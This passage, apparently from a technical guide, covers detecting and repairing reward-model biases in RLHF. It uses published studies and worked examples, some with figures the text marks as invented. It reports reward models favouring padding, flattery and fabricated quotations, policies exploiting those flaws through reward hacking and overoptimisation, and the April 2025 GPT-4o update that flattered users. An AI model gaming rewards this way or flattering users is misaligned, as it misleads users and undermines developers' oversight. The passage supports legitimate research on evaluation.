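Sparse autoencoders can also describe a reward model's internal activity. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports a study of a model with about 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features each, using 125 million tokens. They took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, and removed features one at a time to see how the score changed.

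The reward model penalised "I don't know" and web addresses. It rewarded "Thank you. No problem!" and telling the user "you're right", even when these phrases added nothing to a correct answer. Removing the features usually accounted for only part of the change in score. Features for film titles and famous names didn't lead to any working example.

A reader of the study traced the reward model's penalty for web addresses to the labels in HH-RLHF, where a web address appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred response in 199. Another reader asked whether the researchers could have found the same faults by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. The reply was that the features help isolate an effect, but the study didn't compare the two approaches.

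*SparseRM* (2025) uses similar features from a 9-billion-parameter model to build a small reward model. On questions about truthfulness, its leading features include two described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". These descriptions suggest what to look for, but they don't establish what the model is rewarding.

| Method | Data in the study | Use with a few hundred ranked pairs |
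|---|---|---|
| Principles (Findeis and colleagues) | 30 to 324 pairs per run | Practical, as a source of suspicions |
| Regression (Revel and colleagues) | 160,800 pairs, 19 features | Run it on the unranked pool, then check two or three features against the rankings |
| Learned features (Movva and colleagues) | Seven large datasets | Learn the features from the pool; the rankings can test only strong, common ones |
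| Internal features (*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*) | 125 million tokens, then 2,000 pairs | Practical only if someone has already trained autoencoders for that reward model |

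## Confirming a suspected failure with edited responses, and repairing it

The hypothetical team suspects that its reward model overrates length, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of headings, examples or tone using the pairs it has ranked. It has to change one of these and keep the rest the same.

Edited pairs can confirm a suspected reward-model failure. Someone takes a response, adds or removes one feature, and keeps everything else as close to the original as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and annotators rank them without knowing which is the original.

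### What an edited pair has to show

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give a definition that a team can compute. For a feature A, such as padding, they measure two things:

R(A) = average of [r(version with A) − r(version without A)]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half

The feature is a bias if it raises the reward (R(A) is above 0) but makes the judge like the response less (J(A) is below one half). The original judge was a language model, but in a pilot the annotators should be the judge.

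Confirming a failure requires showing both that a feature changes the reward model's score and that people disagree with the change. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) edited a muddled answer to the question of why cattle can fly so that it opened by plainly stating that they can't. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but people would want that increase too, so it doesn't show a failure. And if people dislike a feature that the reward model also scores down, training will push the policy away from it, so there is nothing to fix.

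The same definition covers features that a reward model wrongly penalises. If people want uncertain answers to include a statement of uncertainty, and deleting that statement raises the reward, the deletion is the edit that people dislike.

### Forty padded responses

For the hypothetical test, the team takes 40 new prompts from its training set. For 20 of them, an editor pads a short response by repeating points and restating the question, without adding facts or headings. For the other 20, the editor cuts the padding from a long response. A second person checks that nothing else has changed, and three annotators rank the original and edited responses in each pair.

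| Invented result | Padded version preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 29 of 40 (73%) | 57% to 84% |
| Majority of annotators | 6 of 40 (15%) | 7% to 29% |

The sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if padding made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go either way. That probability is about 0.006 for the reward model's split of 29 to 11 and about 1 in 120,000 for the annotators' split of 6 to 34. In at least 23 of the 40 pairs, the reward model must have scored the padded version higher when people preferred the plain one, which confirms the fault.

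At the rates used earlier, the 120 judgments cost about $500. Scoring edited responses with the reward model costs almost nothing, so the team can test other features that way first and pay annotators only for those that raise the score. Suppose the team adds headings to 400 responses without changing the text, and the score rises in 212 of them (53%, with an interval of 48% to 58%). Headings then explain little of the original pattern.

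The team should also report the average change in score, because the sign test ignores how large the changes are. An average gain of 0.05 would hardly affect training, but a gain of 1 gives padding as much reward as an improvement that 73% of people would choose.

Annotators may object to padding here that they would skim past in an ordinary pair, because the edited feature is conspicuous when two responses are nearly identical. On the random pairs, people chose the longer response exactly half the time, so they evidently don't mind length in general, though they do mind padding when it is easy to notice.

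### When the edit changes something else

A language model can write edited pairs much faster than a person can, but it often changes more than it should. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the edit was meant to make an answer mention its source. The rewriting model added "According to the statement" but also fixed a grammatical error, changing "FM system" to "FM systems". The score rose from −1.82 to −0.62, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the correction.

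Removing a feature is harder than adding one. He and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to make the edits directly, then had the same model rate how well each edit changed only what was needed. Additions scored 9.4 out of 10 and removals 8.0. Removals improved to 9.3 when a model first picked out the phrases expressing the feature and the rewriter worked from those. A model may be lenient toward its own edits, but a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar ratings, with removals rising from 8.4 to 9.2.

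Rewriting models may also tidy the text they edit. If the invented team had only added padding, every padded version would have been the tidier one, and a reward model that favoured tidy prose would have appeared to favour padding. The team therefore edited in both directions. Suppose the reward model scored the padded version higher in 16 of the 20 pairs where the editor added padding and in 13 of the 20 where the editor cut it. A preference for edited text can't fully explain these results, because it would have favoured the plain version in the second group.

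He and colleagues credit Reber and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, with another remedy, the double-rewrite correction. The rewriter removes the feature and then puts it back, so that both of the versions compared have been through it:

effect of padding ≈ r(padding removed, then restored) − r(padding removed)

Suppose a padded response scores 3.0, and the padding accounts for 0.5 of that. The rewriter cuts the padding, which lowers the score by 0.5, but also tidies the prose, which raises it by 0.3. The new version scores 2.8, so comparing it with the original makes padding appear to add only 0.2. When the rewriter restores the padding, the score rises to 3.3 because the prose is still tidy. The difference between the two rewritten versions is the correct 0.5.

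The correction removes only the side effects that both rewritten versions share. If the rewriter makes the tone more formal whenever it adds padding, the measured effect of padding still includes the effect of the formal tone, and someone has to read the pairs to notice.

### Searching for faults that nobody suspected

Wang and colleagues used edited pairs to search for new faults in an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork that led RewardBench 2 at the time. Their search had five steps:

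1. They chose 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had language models write prompts on each.
2. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
3. A language model read several answers to the same prompt and proposed features that were more common among the high-scoring ones. The researchers had reversed the scores it saw, so that it would look for undesirable features.
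4. Another model added each proposed feature to responses to 16 or 32 prompts. The researchers kept the features that best combined a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.
5. A language model wrote four variations on each surviving feature, and the testing began again. Five rounds covered 320 features per topic.

The researchers then tested the remaining candidates on held-out prompts, using rewriting models from three companies. After they removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't object to, 17 candidates were left, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed, meaning that the reward model significantly favoured the feature and the judge significantly disfavoured it. This last test used a stricter threshold, which may explain why some of the other seven did not pass.

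The most surprising candidate was putting three spaces between words. It began with a typo in one sampled response about politics, and the search reached it in steps:

| Feature tested | Average change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

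The first idea was wrong, because the reward model penalised typos, but variations on it led to the discovery that the model rewarded triple spaces. The model had this preference on most conversational topics, but not all. A pilot that ranked only ordinary responses would never have found the preference, though it may never matter if no policy writes triple spaces.

In the other, more worrying case, the search found that the reward model favoured answers to questions about plausible but made-up events when they included a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one edited pair, the original response said it couldn't verify a change to a video game, and the edited one added an invented denial from the game's developer. The researchers suspected a broader fault and tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which implies that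 93% of people would choose the invented version, but the judge preferred it in only 16% of pairs.

Biases can also depend on the prompt. The same reward model gave higher scores to bold type across a broad mix of prompts, but to lists only when users asked for how-to guides. A team should therefore make its edited pairs from responses to the prompts its policy will train on.

No people ranked these pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of judge matters little because readers can see from the examples that the edits make the responses worse. That is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, but less so for some other candidates, such as ending with "Hope this helps!" or suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory. The search also discards features that people dislike if the judge and the reward model both favor them, and this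 error is harder to notice.

Another limitation is that only one version in each pair had been through a rewriter, because the researchers saved money by using the original response as the version without the feature. Using three rewriters guards against the habits of any one of them, but not against habits they share. One of the 17 features was also already present in a third of the original responses, so its measured effect would be too small.

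A pilot can supply the missing human judgments of the edited pairs. By Lee's formula, if people reject a feature in 80% of edited pairs, 29 pairs are enough to detect that preference, so checking ten features would take about 290 pairs.

### Starting from 50 preference pairs

The search above proposes features first and asks about their quality later. He and colleagues began with existing human preferences, which is closer to what a pilot does. They trained a small language model to read two responses and name features that might explain why the reward model scored one higher. They then tested each feature in both directions:

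- Add it to the lower-scoring response. The score should rise.
- Remove it from the higher-scoring response. The score should fall.

A feature passes only if adding it raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score. If the edits merely tidied the prose, the score would rise in both cases and the feature would fail.

Most explanations failed. Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of the features that GPT-4o proposed passed both halves of the test, as did 38% to 48% of those from the trained models. These rates overstate how many explanations were right, because any change in the right direction, however small, counts as a pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the features would pass. A team that infers a likely cause from reading its disagreements should expect to be wrong often.

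To look for faults, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept a feature only if it passed the two-way test and came from a pair on which the reward model contradicted a clear human preference. For RM-Mistral-7B, a language model then grouped what was left into six features. The paper illustrates them with edits to one sentence, which tells a user to expect around 70% accuracy from an updated model:

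| Feature | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Padding | States the 70% figure a second time |
| Polished style | Uses more formal words |
| Mirroring the user | Repeats the earlier accuracy that the user gave |
| Broader scope | Brings in precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Assertiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of 80–90% |

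That is a useful list to get from 50 pairs. It probably came from even fewer, because a reward model that agrees with people on 70% of pairs would disagree with them on only about 15 of the 50.

The human filter provides weaker evidence than a human ranking of the edited pair. People may have rejected a response for a factual error while liking its polished style. The style would still pass the filter, because the reward model disagreed with people on that pair and rewarded the polish. To find out whether people dislike the polish, someone has to show them the same response with and without it.

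### Biases in five reward models

Correctness can replace the human ranking on questions with a known answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *One Bias After Another* to test four recent, highly ranked reward models and one from 2023.

| Bias | How the researchers tested it | What they found | Did a linear correction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Gave correct maths answers in about 170 or 480 words | The 2023 model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them | Yes |
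| Hedging | Opened the answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Yes |
| Position | Moved the correct option around the list | Results shifted by 2% to 28% | Yes, in three models |
| Agreeing with the user | Had the user suggest a wrong answer | The models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | Not without losing useful agreement |
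| Model style | Compared rewards with how typical a response was of each of ten language models | Weak correlations, about 0.1 on average | No |

Some of the newer models preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, the reverse of the usual length bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. A team that assumed the usual bias and subtracted points for length would make such a model worse.

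For hedging, Fein and colleagues set out how a capable reward model should rank four versions of an answer:

direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

All five models broke this order by scoring a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

The test for agreement used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer, so the errors came from the user's suggestion rather than a lack of knowledge.

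#### How the linear correction works

Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over responses with a feature and over responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for the feature. They then subtracted that direction from every response before scoring it:

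h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how much of the feature the response contains, and α sets how much of it to remove. Setting α to 1 removes all of it.

After the correction for hedging, each reward model preferred direct answers on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong, which is how expressed confidence should work. The correction for agreement failed because agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong lay along largely the same direction, so the correction removed both.

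Too strong a correction can destroy useful information, and no single correction strength (α) suited every model. In another test, the researchers attached low, medium or high confidence labels to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred label correlated with correctness. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α at 1, then fell to 0.01 with α at 1.5. For another, it stayed at 0.35 with α at 0.5 and dropped to 0.13 with α at 1.

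### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on where the fault came from.

| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer guidelines and new labels | The people who labelled the training data rewarded the feature themselves | New labels are slow and expensive |
| Targeted new pairs | The labels were sound, but the feature often went along with quality | The model learns to penalise the feature everywhere |
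| Internal correction | The team can change the model's weights but can't easily retrain it | Useful information goes too |

The invented team can tell the first two apart by having its annotators re-rank 40 of the reward model's training pairs. If the original labels favoured padding and the new rankings don't, the original instructions or annotators were at fault, and labelling more pairs in the same way would repeat the mistake.

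There is little direct evidence on whether clearer guidelines produce better votes. In the closest test, Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 votes against refusals, and their reward model became much safer. This suggests that correcting bad labels can help a great deal, but it is unknown whether rewritten instructions would have produced better votes.

He and colleagues tested targeted pairs. They took existing preference pairs, left the preferred response alone, and added one of the suspect features to the rejected response. A language model checked that the preferred response was still better. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. The mixing matters, since REFORM's shortcut of training only on new examples left a reward model barely better than guessing. They compared the result with training on the same total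 number of ordinary pairs:

| Reward model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork 1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
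| Skywork 1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data accounted for more than half of the improvement for every model. The targeted pairs accounted for most of the improvement on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models, but made little difference to the third model on either benchmark. General accuracy, measured on a separate benchmark, changed by less than two points in each case.

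Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, compared training with an internal correction that changes only the reward model's final layer. Their method learns a separate correction for each of several features, such as length and confidence, then applies those that most affect the scores on a new set of responses. Choosing them requires no human preferences. With 100 responses from each part of a benchmark, the method made the same choice as it did with all of them in 89% of trials. The results below are averages over five reward models:

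| Repair | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Training on edited pairs | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| An existing robust training method | +4.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| Correcting one feature | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| Correcting several features | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |

The internal correction did best, but its developers also built and ran the alternatives. The largest gain, 18 points, was on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human preferences that conflict with surface style. The reward models started from a very low base there, and after the gain they matched the human preferences only 51% of the time, no better than chance. These gains cannot be compared with those of He and colleagues, because the two papers report different starting scores for RM-Mistral-7B on JudgeBiasBench (63.2% and 69.0%).

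Targeted pairs are a sensible first choice for the invented team. Its annotators reject padding, so the team doesn't need to rewrite their instructions, and it already has a procedure for making padded versions. An internal correction would be quicker to try if the team had downloaded the reward model and lacked its training data.

### Testing the repair on fresh pairs

The team should test a repaired reward model on pairs that come from new prompts and were edited by a different model or a person. The reward model will do well on the pairs used to repair it, but it may only have memorised them or learned to recognise the rewriter's style. For example, if one language model wrote all the padded versions and often began a sentence with "In other words", the reward model could learn to penalise that phrase and still reward every other kind of padding.

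The test also has to include responses that are longer because they contain useful information. If the longer response is the worse one in every new training pair, the model can fit the pairs most easily by penalizing length, which could produce the reversed bias that Fein and colleagues found in newer models. So the invented team makes two fresh sets of 40 edited pairs, one in which the edits add padding and one in which they add information the user needs. It scores both sets with the old and the repaired model and has annotators rank the responses in each pair.

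| Invented result: longer version preferred | Old model | Repaired model | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added | 28 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Useful information added | 35 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The repair appears to succeed in the first row, but the second row shows that the model now undervalues useful information as well. The team could add training pairs in which the longer response is better, then retrain. It would need to test the result on another fresh set, because it chose this change after seeing the scores on the current one.

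Overall accuracy needs a separate check. Fein and colleagues tested their corrected models on RewardBench 2, where average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they corrected length, position and hedging together. They had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five points, which is generous because the top five models on that leaderboard are only about five points apart. They also had the models pick the best of 64 responses to new prompts. The average strength of the link between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, but they had built a new correction for these open-ended prompts instead of reusing the one from maths problems.

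The invented team can reuse its random pairs for this check, as long as it didn't use any of them in the repair. The old model agreed with people on 76 of the 108 pairs with a clear majority. If the repaired model agrees on only 60, the repair has probably done more harm than good. But if the team tries ten repairs and keeps the one that does best on these 108 pairs, some of that success will be luck, and the team will need new random pairs to estimate that repair's true agreement rate.

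A repair that passes all of these tests can still move the bias to a feature that nobody edited, and a policy may learn to exploit that feature during training before anyone detects the bias.

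## Failures that appear only when a model is trained against the reward

A reward model can pass every test in a pilot and still fail in training. The pilot may have missed a rare fault by chance, or training may have moved the policy toward responses that the pilot did not include.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when the test pairs differ substantially from the policy's current outputs. The invented batch matched those outputs only at the start of training.

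### How training makes rare responses common

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for the policy that best balances the reward against the KL penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward model's score, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and ∝ means "is proportional to". When β is 0.1 and one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of about 22,000.

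Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 1.5 points above everything else. The formula multiplies its odds by e^15, or about 3.3 million, so the ideal policy would write it about three quarters of the time. The 480 responses in the invented batch had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one. Real training moves the policy toward this ideal but usually stops well short of it.

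### Rising reward and falling quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses instead. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these models and tracked both the score being optimised (the proxy reward) and the score from the 6-billion-parameter model (the true reward).

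The proxy reward kept rising. The true reward rose at first, then peaked and fell, which is called overoptimisation. The researchers fitted a formula to the true reward for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/ρ), the term in the KL penalty, over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

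Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it would produce less true reward than the proxy indicated, but the true reward would never go down. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

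These experiments are old, and a reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, but the same pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

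A team can't use these formulas to work out how many labels would prevent the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Three studies tested whether accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts the quality of the trained policy, and their results differed. If accuracy does predict quality, a team can rely on the pilot's agreement rate.

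*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* used ten reward models trained with different shares of the labels reversed. It treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as proxies, then compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement in true reward a policy achieved when optimised against that proxy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' scores on its benchmark with results on maths, coding and other tasks. It uses the reward models both to pick the best of 16 responses and to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

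Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgment as the final measure. They had each of nine reward models choose between responses from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, then trained a separate copy of that model on each set of choices with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. They collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena covering the nine copies and three unaltered models.

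| Study | Reward models | Use | Link between accuracy and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | Best-of-n | Correlation of 0.75 |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | PPO | Correlation of 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | A rough guide to the weakest models only |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Correlation of 0.77 |

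Accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts training results. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, and some of the top-scoring reward models then failed to improve the policy at all. Results also got worse with a smaller mismatch, when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

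Frick and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy. Among their measures based on human preferences, plain pairwise accuracy predicted the votes best. But its correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the best of many measures they compared. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. All nine reward models were popular and highly ranked, so a benchmark had little difference in quality to detect. Four of the nine policies finished slightly below the model they started from, although the gaps were within the margin of error.

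The studies also used different measures and training methods. A policy can improve at maths without becoming more popular with Chatbot Arena users, and DPO on a fixed set of responses gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a flaw than PPO does.

The hypothetical team would have good reason not to train if the agreement rate were near 50%, and reason to keep testing if it were 70%. Choosing a reward model with 75% agreement over one with 70% may make no difference to the trained policy.

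In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, accuracy was most predictive for PPO on pairs that matched a high-quality response with a middling one, which supports including top-against-median pairs among those ranked. Sampling responses from the policy itself did not clearly improve on the benchmark's original responses (the correlations for PPO were about 0.65 and 0.61). This weakens the case for sampling from the policy only slightly, because reversing labels at random makes a reward model noisy, and a noisy model may have few faults tied to one policy's typical outputs.

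### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens when a team repairs one bias and then trains a policy. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Their training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. To discourage long answers, they changed the reward to

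reward = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

and ran the training four times at each of three strengths, with λ at 0, 4 and 8.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

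The penalty fixed the length problem and didn't change accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so a team that checked only those two measures would have seen no problem. But the penalty must have caused the damage to confidence and trivia accuracy, because neither changed when the model was trained without it.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Removing the reward for one feature shifts the training pressure to others. Hedging takes words, so a policy trained to be brief will tend to drop it, and reward models already score confident answers higher.

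The penalty was large, however. With λ at 8, cutting 34 tokens is worth 2.7 points, enough by the Bradley-Terry formula to outweigh a preference that 94% of people share. A smaller penalty might have done less harm. Confidence also rose only slightly compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy, so some of the damage may have come from leaving out useful content.

In the training runs, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to the user, although Lamparth and colleagues had expected it to encourage flattery too. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could plausibly favour them.

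#### Repairs that looked successful before optimisation

The researchers also tested two published length corrections by using five reward models to pick the best of several responses. One correction estimates how the score varies with length across all responses and subtracts that trend. It appeared to work on a set of general prompts, where it cut the average strength of the link between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

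When comparing answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their earlier length bias in either direction. This trend matters because best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

The other was the linear correction from *One Bias After Another*. It did better, and response quality improved with four of the five reward models.

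### Why audit scores can't separate a cured bias from a relocated one

Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results of a repair by comparing the policy trained on the repaired reward with the one trained on the original. They check whether true quality went up or down and whether any other unwanted feature changed.

| | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
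|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Cured bias | Improvement with a side effect |
| Quality stays the same | No effect | Relocated bias |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Relocated bias, with harm |

They then prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can always distinguish a cured bias from a side effect, a relocated bias or an overcorrection. The result covers accuracy, calibration, the link between reward and length, and any combination of such measures, even if the team knows the true quality of every response in the audit.

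The proof holds the audit, the reward model and the repair fixed and varies only the policy that training starts from. Four starting policies lead to four different outcomes, even though the audit scores don't change.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence both follow normal distributions in the policy's responses, measured in standard deviations. The reward model gives 0.1 points for each standard deviation of length, and β is also 0.1. If the team removes that reward, the formula for the ideal policy implies that average length will fall by one standard deviation. The effect on confidence depends on how the two features go together in the starting policy:

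| Correlation between length and confidence | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | Rises by 0.5 standard deviations |
| 0 | None |
| +0.5 | Falls by 0.5 standard deviations |

If other language models wrote the audit's responses, the audit can't reveal which row applies.

The theorem assumes that each prompt gets a single response, the KL penalty has a fixed strength, and training reaches the ideal policy. It also assumes that the audit stays the same when the starting policy changes, which is true of a public benchmark but not of a pilot that samples from the policy. The proof shows only that four such starting policies exist, not that they are common.

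The invented team is therefore better placed than a team with only benchmark scores. It could, in principle, predict what training will do by reweighting its sampled responses by e^(r/β), but it can't reweight a response that it never sampled, and with a weak KL penalty a handful of responses would carry nearly all the weight.

A second theorem shows that the team can tell the outcomes apart if it measures true quality and every unwanted feature in the policies trained before and after the repair. This requires a complete list of unwanted features, with no duplicates, and exact averages. A real team has an incomplete list and noisy averages, so it can at best conclude that the bias didn't move to any feature on its list.

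Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported all of it. In five, including the two whose corrections the team had retested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't report what happened to other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in policy quality. The repairs may still have worked, but nobody has shown that they did so without side effects.

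### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, a date given in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The updated model flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company announced that it was rolling the update back. A week after the release, a second account from OpenAI described the checks it had made beforehand:

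| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that something was off about the model's behaviour |

OpenAI's hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI went ahead with the release. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the company's decision to let automated evaluations and user trials overrule the testers' impressions the biggest miss.

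OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Users in the trial liked the model, so a rule that stopped training when human preference stopped rising would not have stopped this release. As with errors that annotators share with a reward model, the team needs a check that doesn't rely on preferences, such as asking directly whether a response flatters the user or agrees with a mistake. It also needs to decide in advance what to do if an expert objects.

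### Ranking best-of-n responses at n = 4, 16 and 64

Best-of-n selection lets a team see some of what training will favour without training anything, and a larger n applies more selection pressure. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that a bias that judges did not prefer for its own sake appeared in 20% of selected responses at n = 1 and 60% at n = 16.

The divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is at most

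log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula above comes from the distribution of u, the share of the policy's possible responses that score lower than a given one. For a single response sampled from the policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n·u^(n−1), and the formula is the average of the logarithm of that density.

Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, which it is if no two responses are identical or tied. But language models do produce the same response more than once, especially when answers are short, and then the true divergence is lower. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, each with probability one half. Best-of-4 picks the higher-scoring one 15 times in 16, so the true divergence is 0.46, but the formula gives 0.64.

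The invented team could run the test like this:

1. Take 60 new prompts from the training set and sample 65 responses to each from the policy.
2. Set one response aside as the ordinary one. Find the highest-scored response among the first 4 of the others, the first 16, and all 64.
3. Have three annotators compare each winner with the ordinary response, without knowing which is which.
4. Have them also compare the winner from 64 directly with the winner from 16.
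5. Count length, headings, expressions of confidence and flattery in the winners at each n.

The same response is often the best at more than one n. The best of 16 is among the first 4 a quarter of the time, and the best of 64 is among the first 16 just as often. So step 3 should need about 150 different comparisons instead of 180, and step 4 about 45. With three annotators, that comes to 585 judgments, or about $2,400 at the rate used earlier.

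| n | Divergence, at most | Average gain in reward | Annotators prefer the winner (invented) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 54% to 77% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 57% to 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3 | 34 of 60 (57%) | 44% to 68% |

The reward rises at every step, but human preference seems to fall after n = 16. The intervals overlap, so the last column alone can't confirm the fall. The direct comparison is more sensitive. Suppose annotators prefer the winner from 64 on only 17 of the 45 prompts where the two winners differ, with an interval of 25% to 52%. The extra reward then brings little or no improvement that people want. The team should read the 28 responses that lost, look for a shared feature, and test it with edited pairs before training.

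#### What best-of-n leaves out

Training can still go wrong even if the test finds no problems. Best-of-64 can't make any response more than 64 times as likely, so the one-in-a-million response from the earlier example would still almost never appear. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

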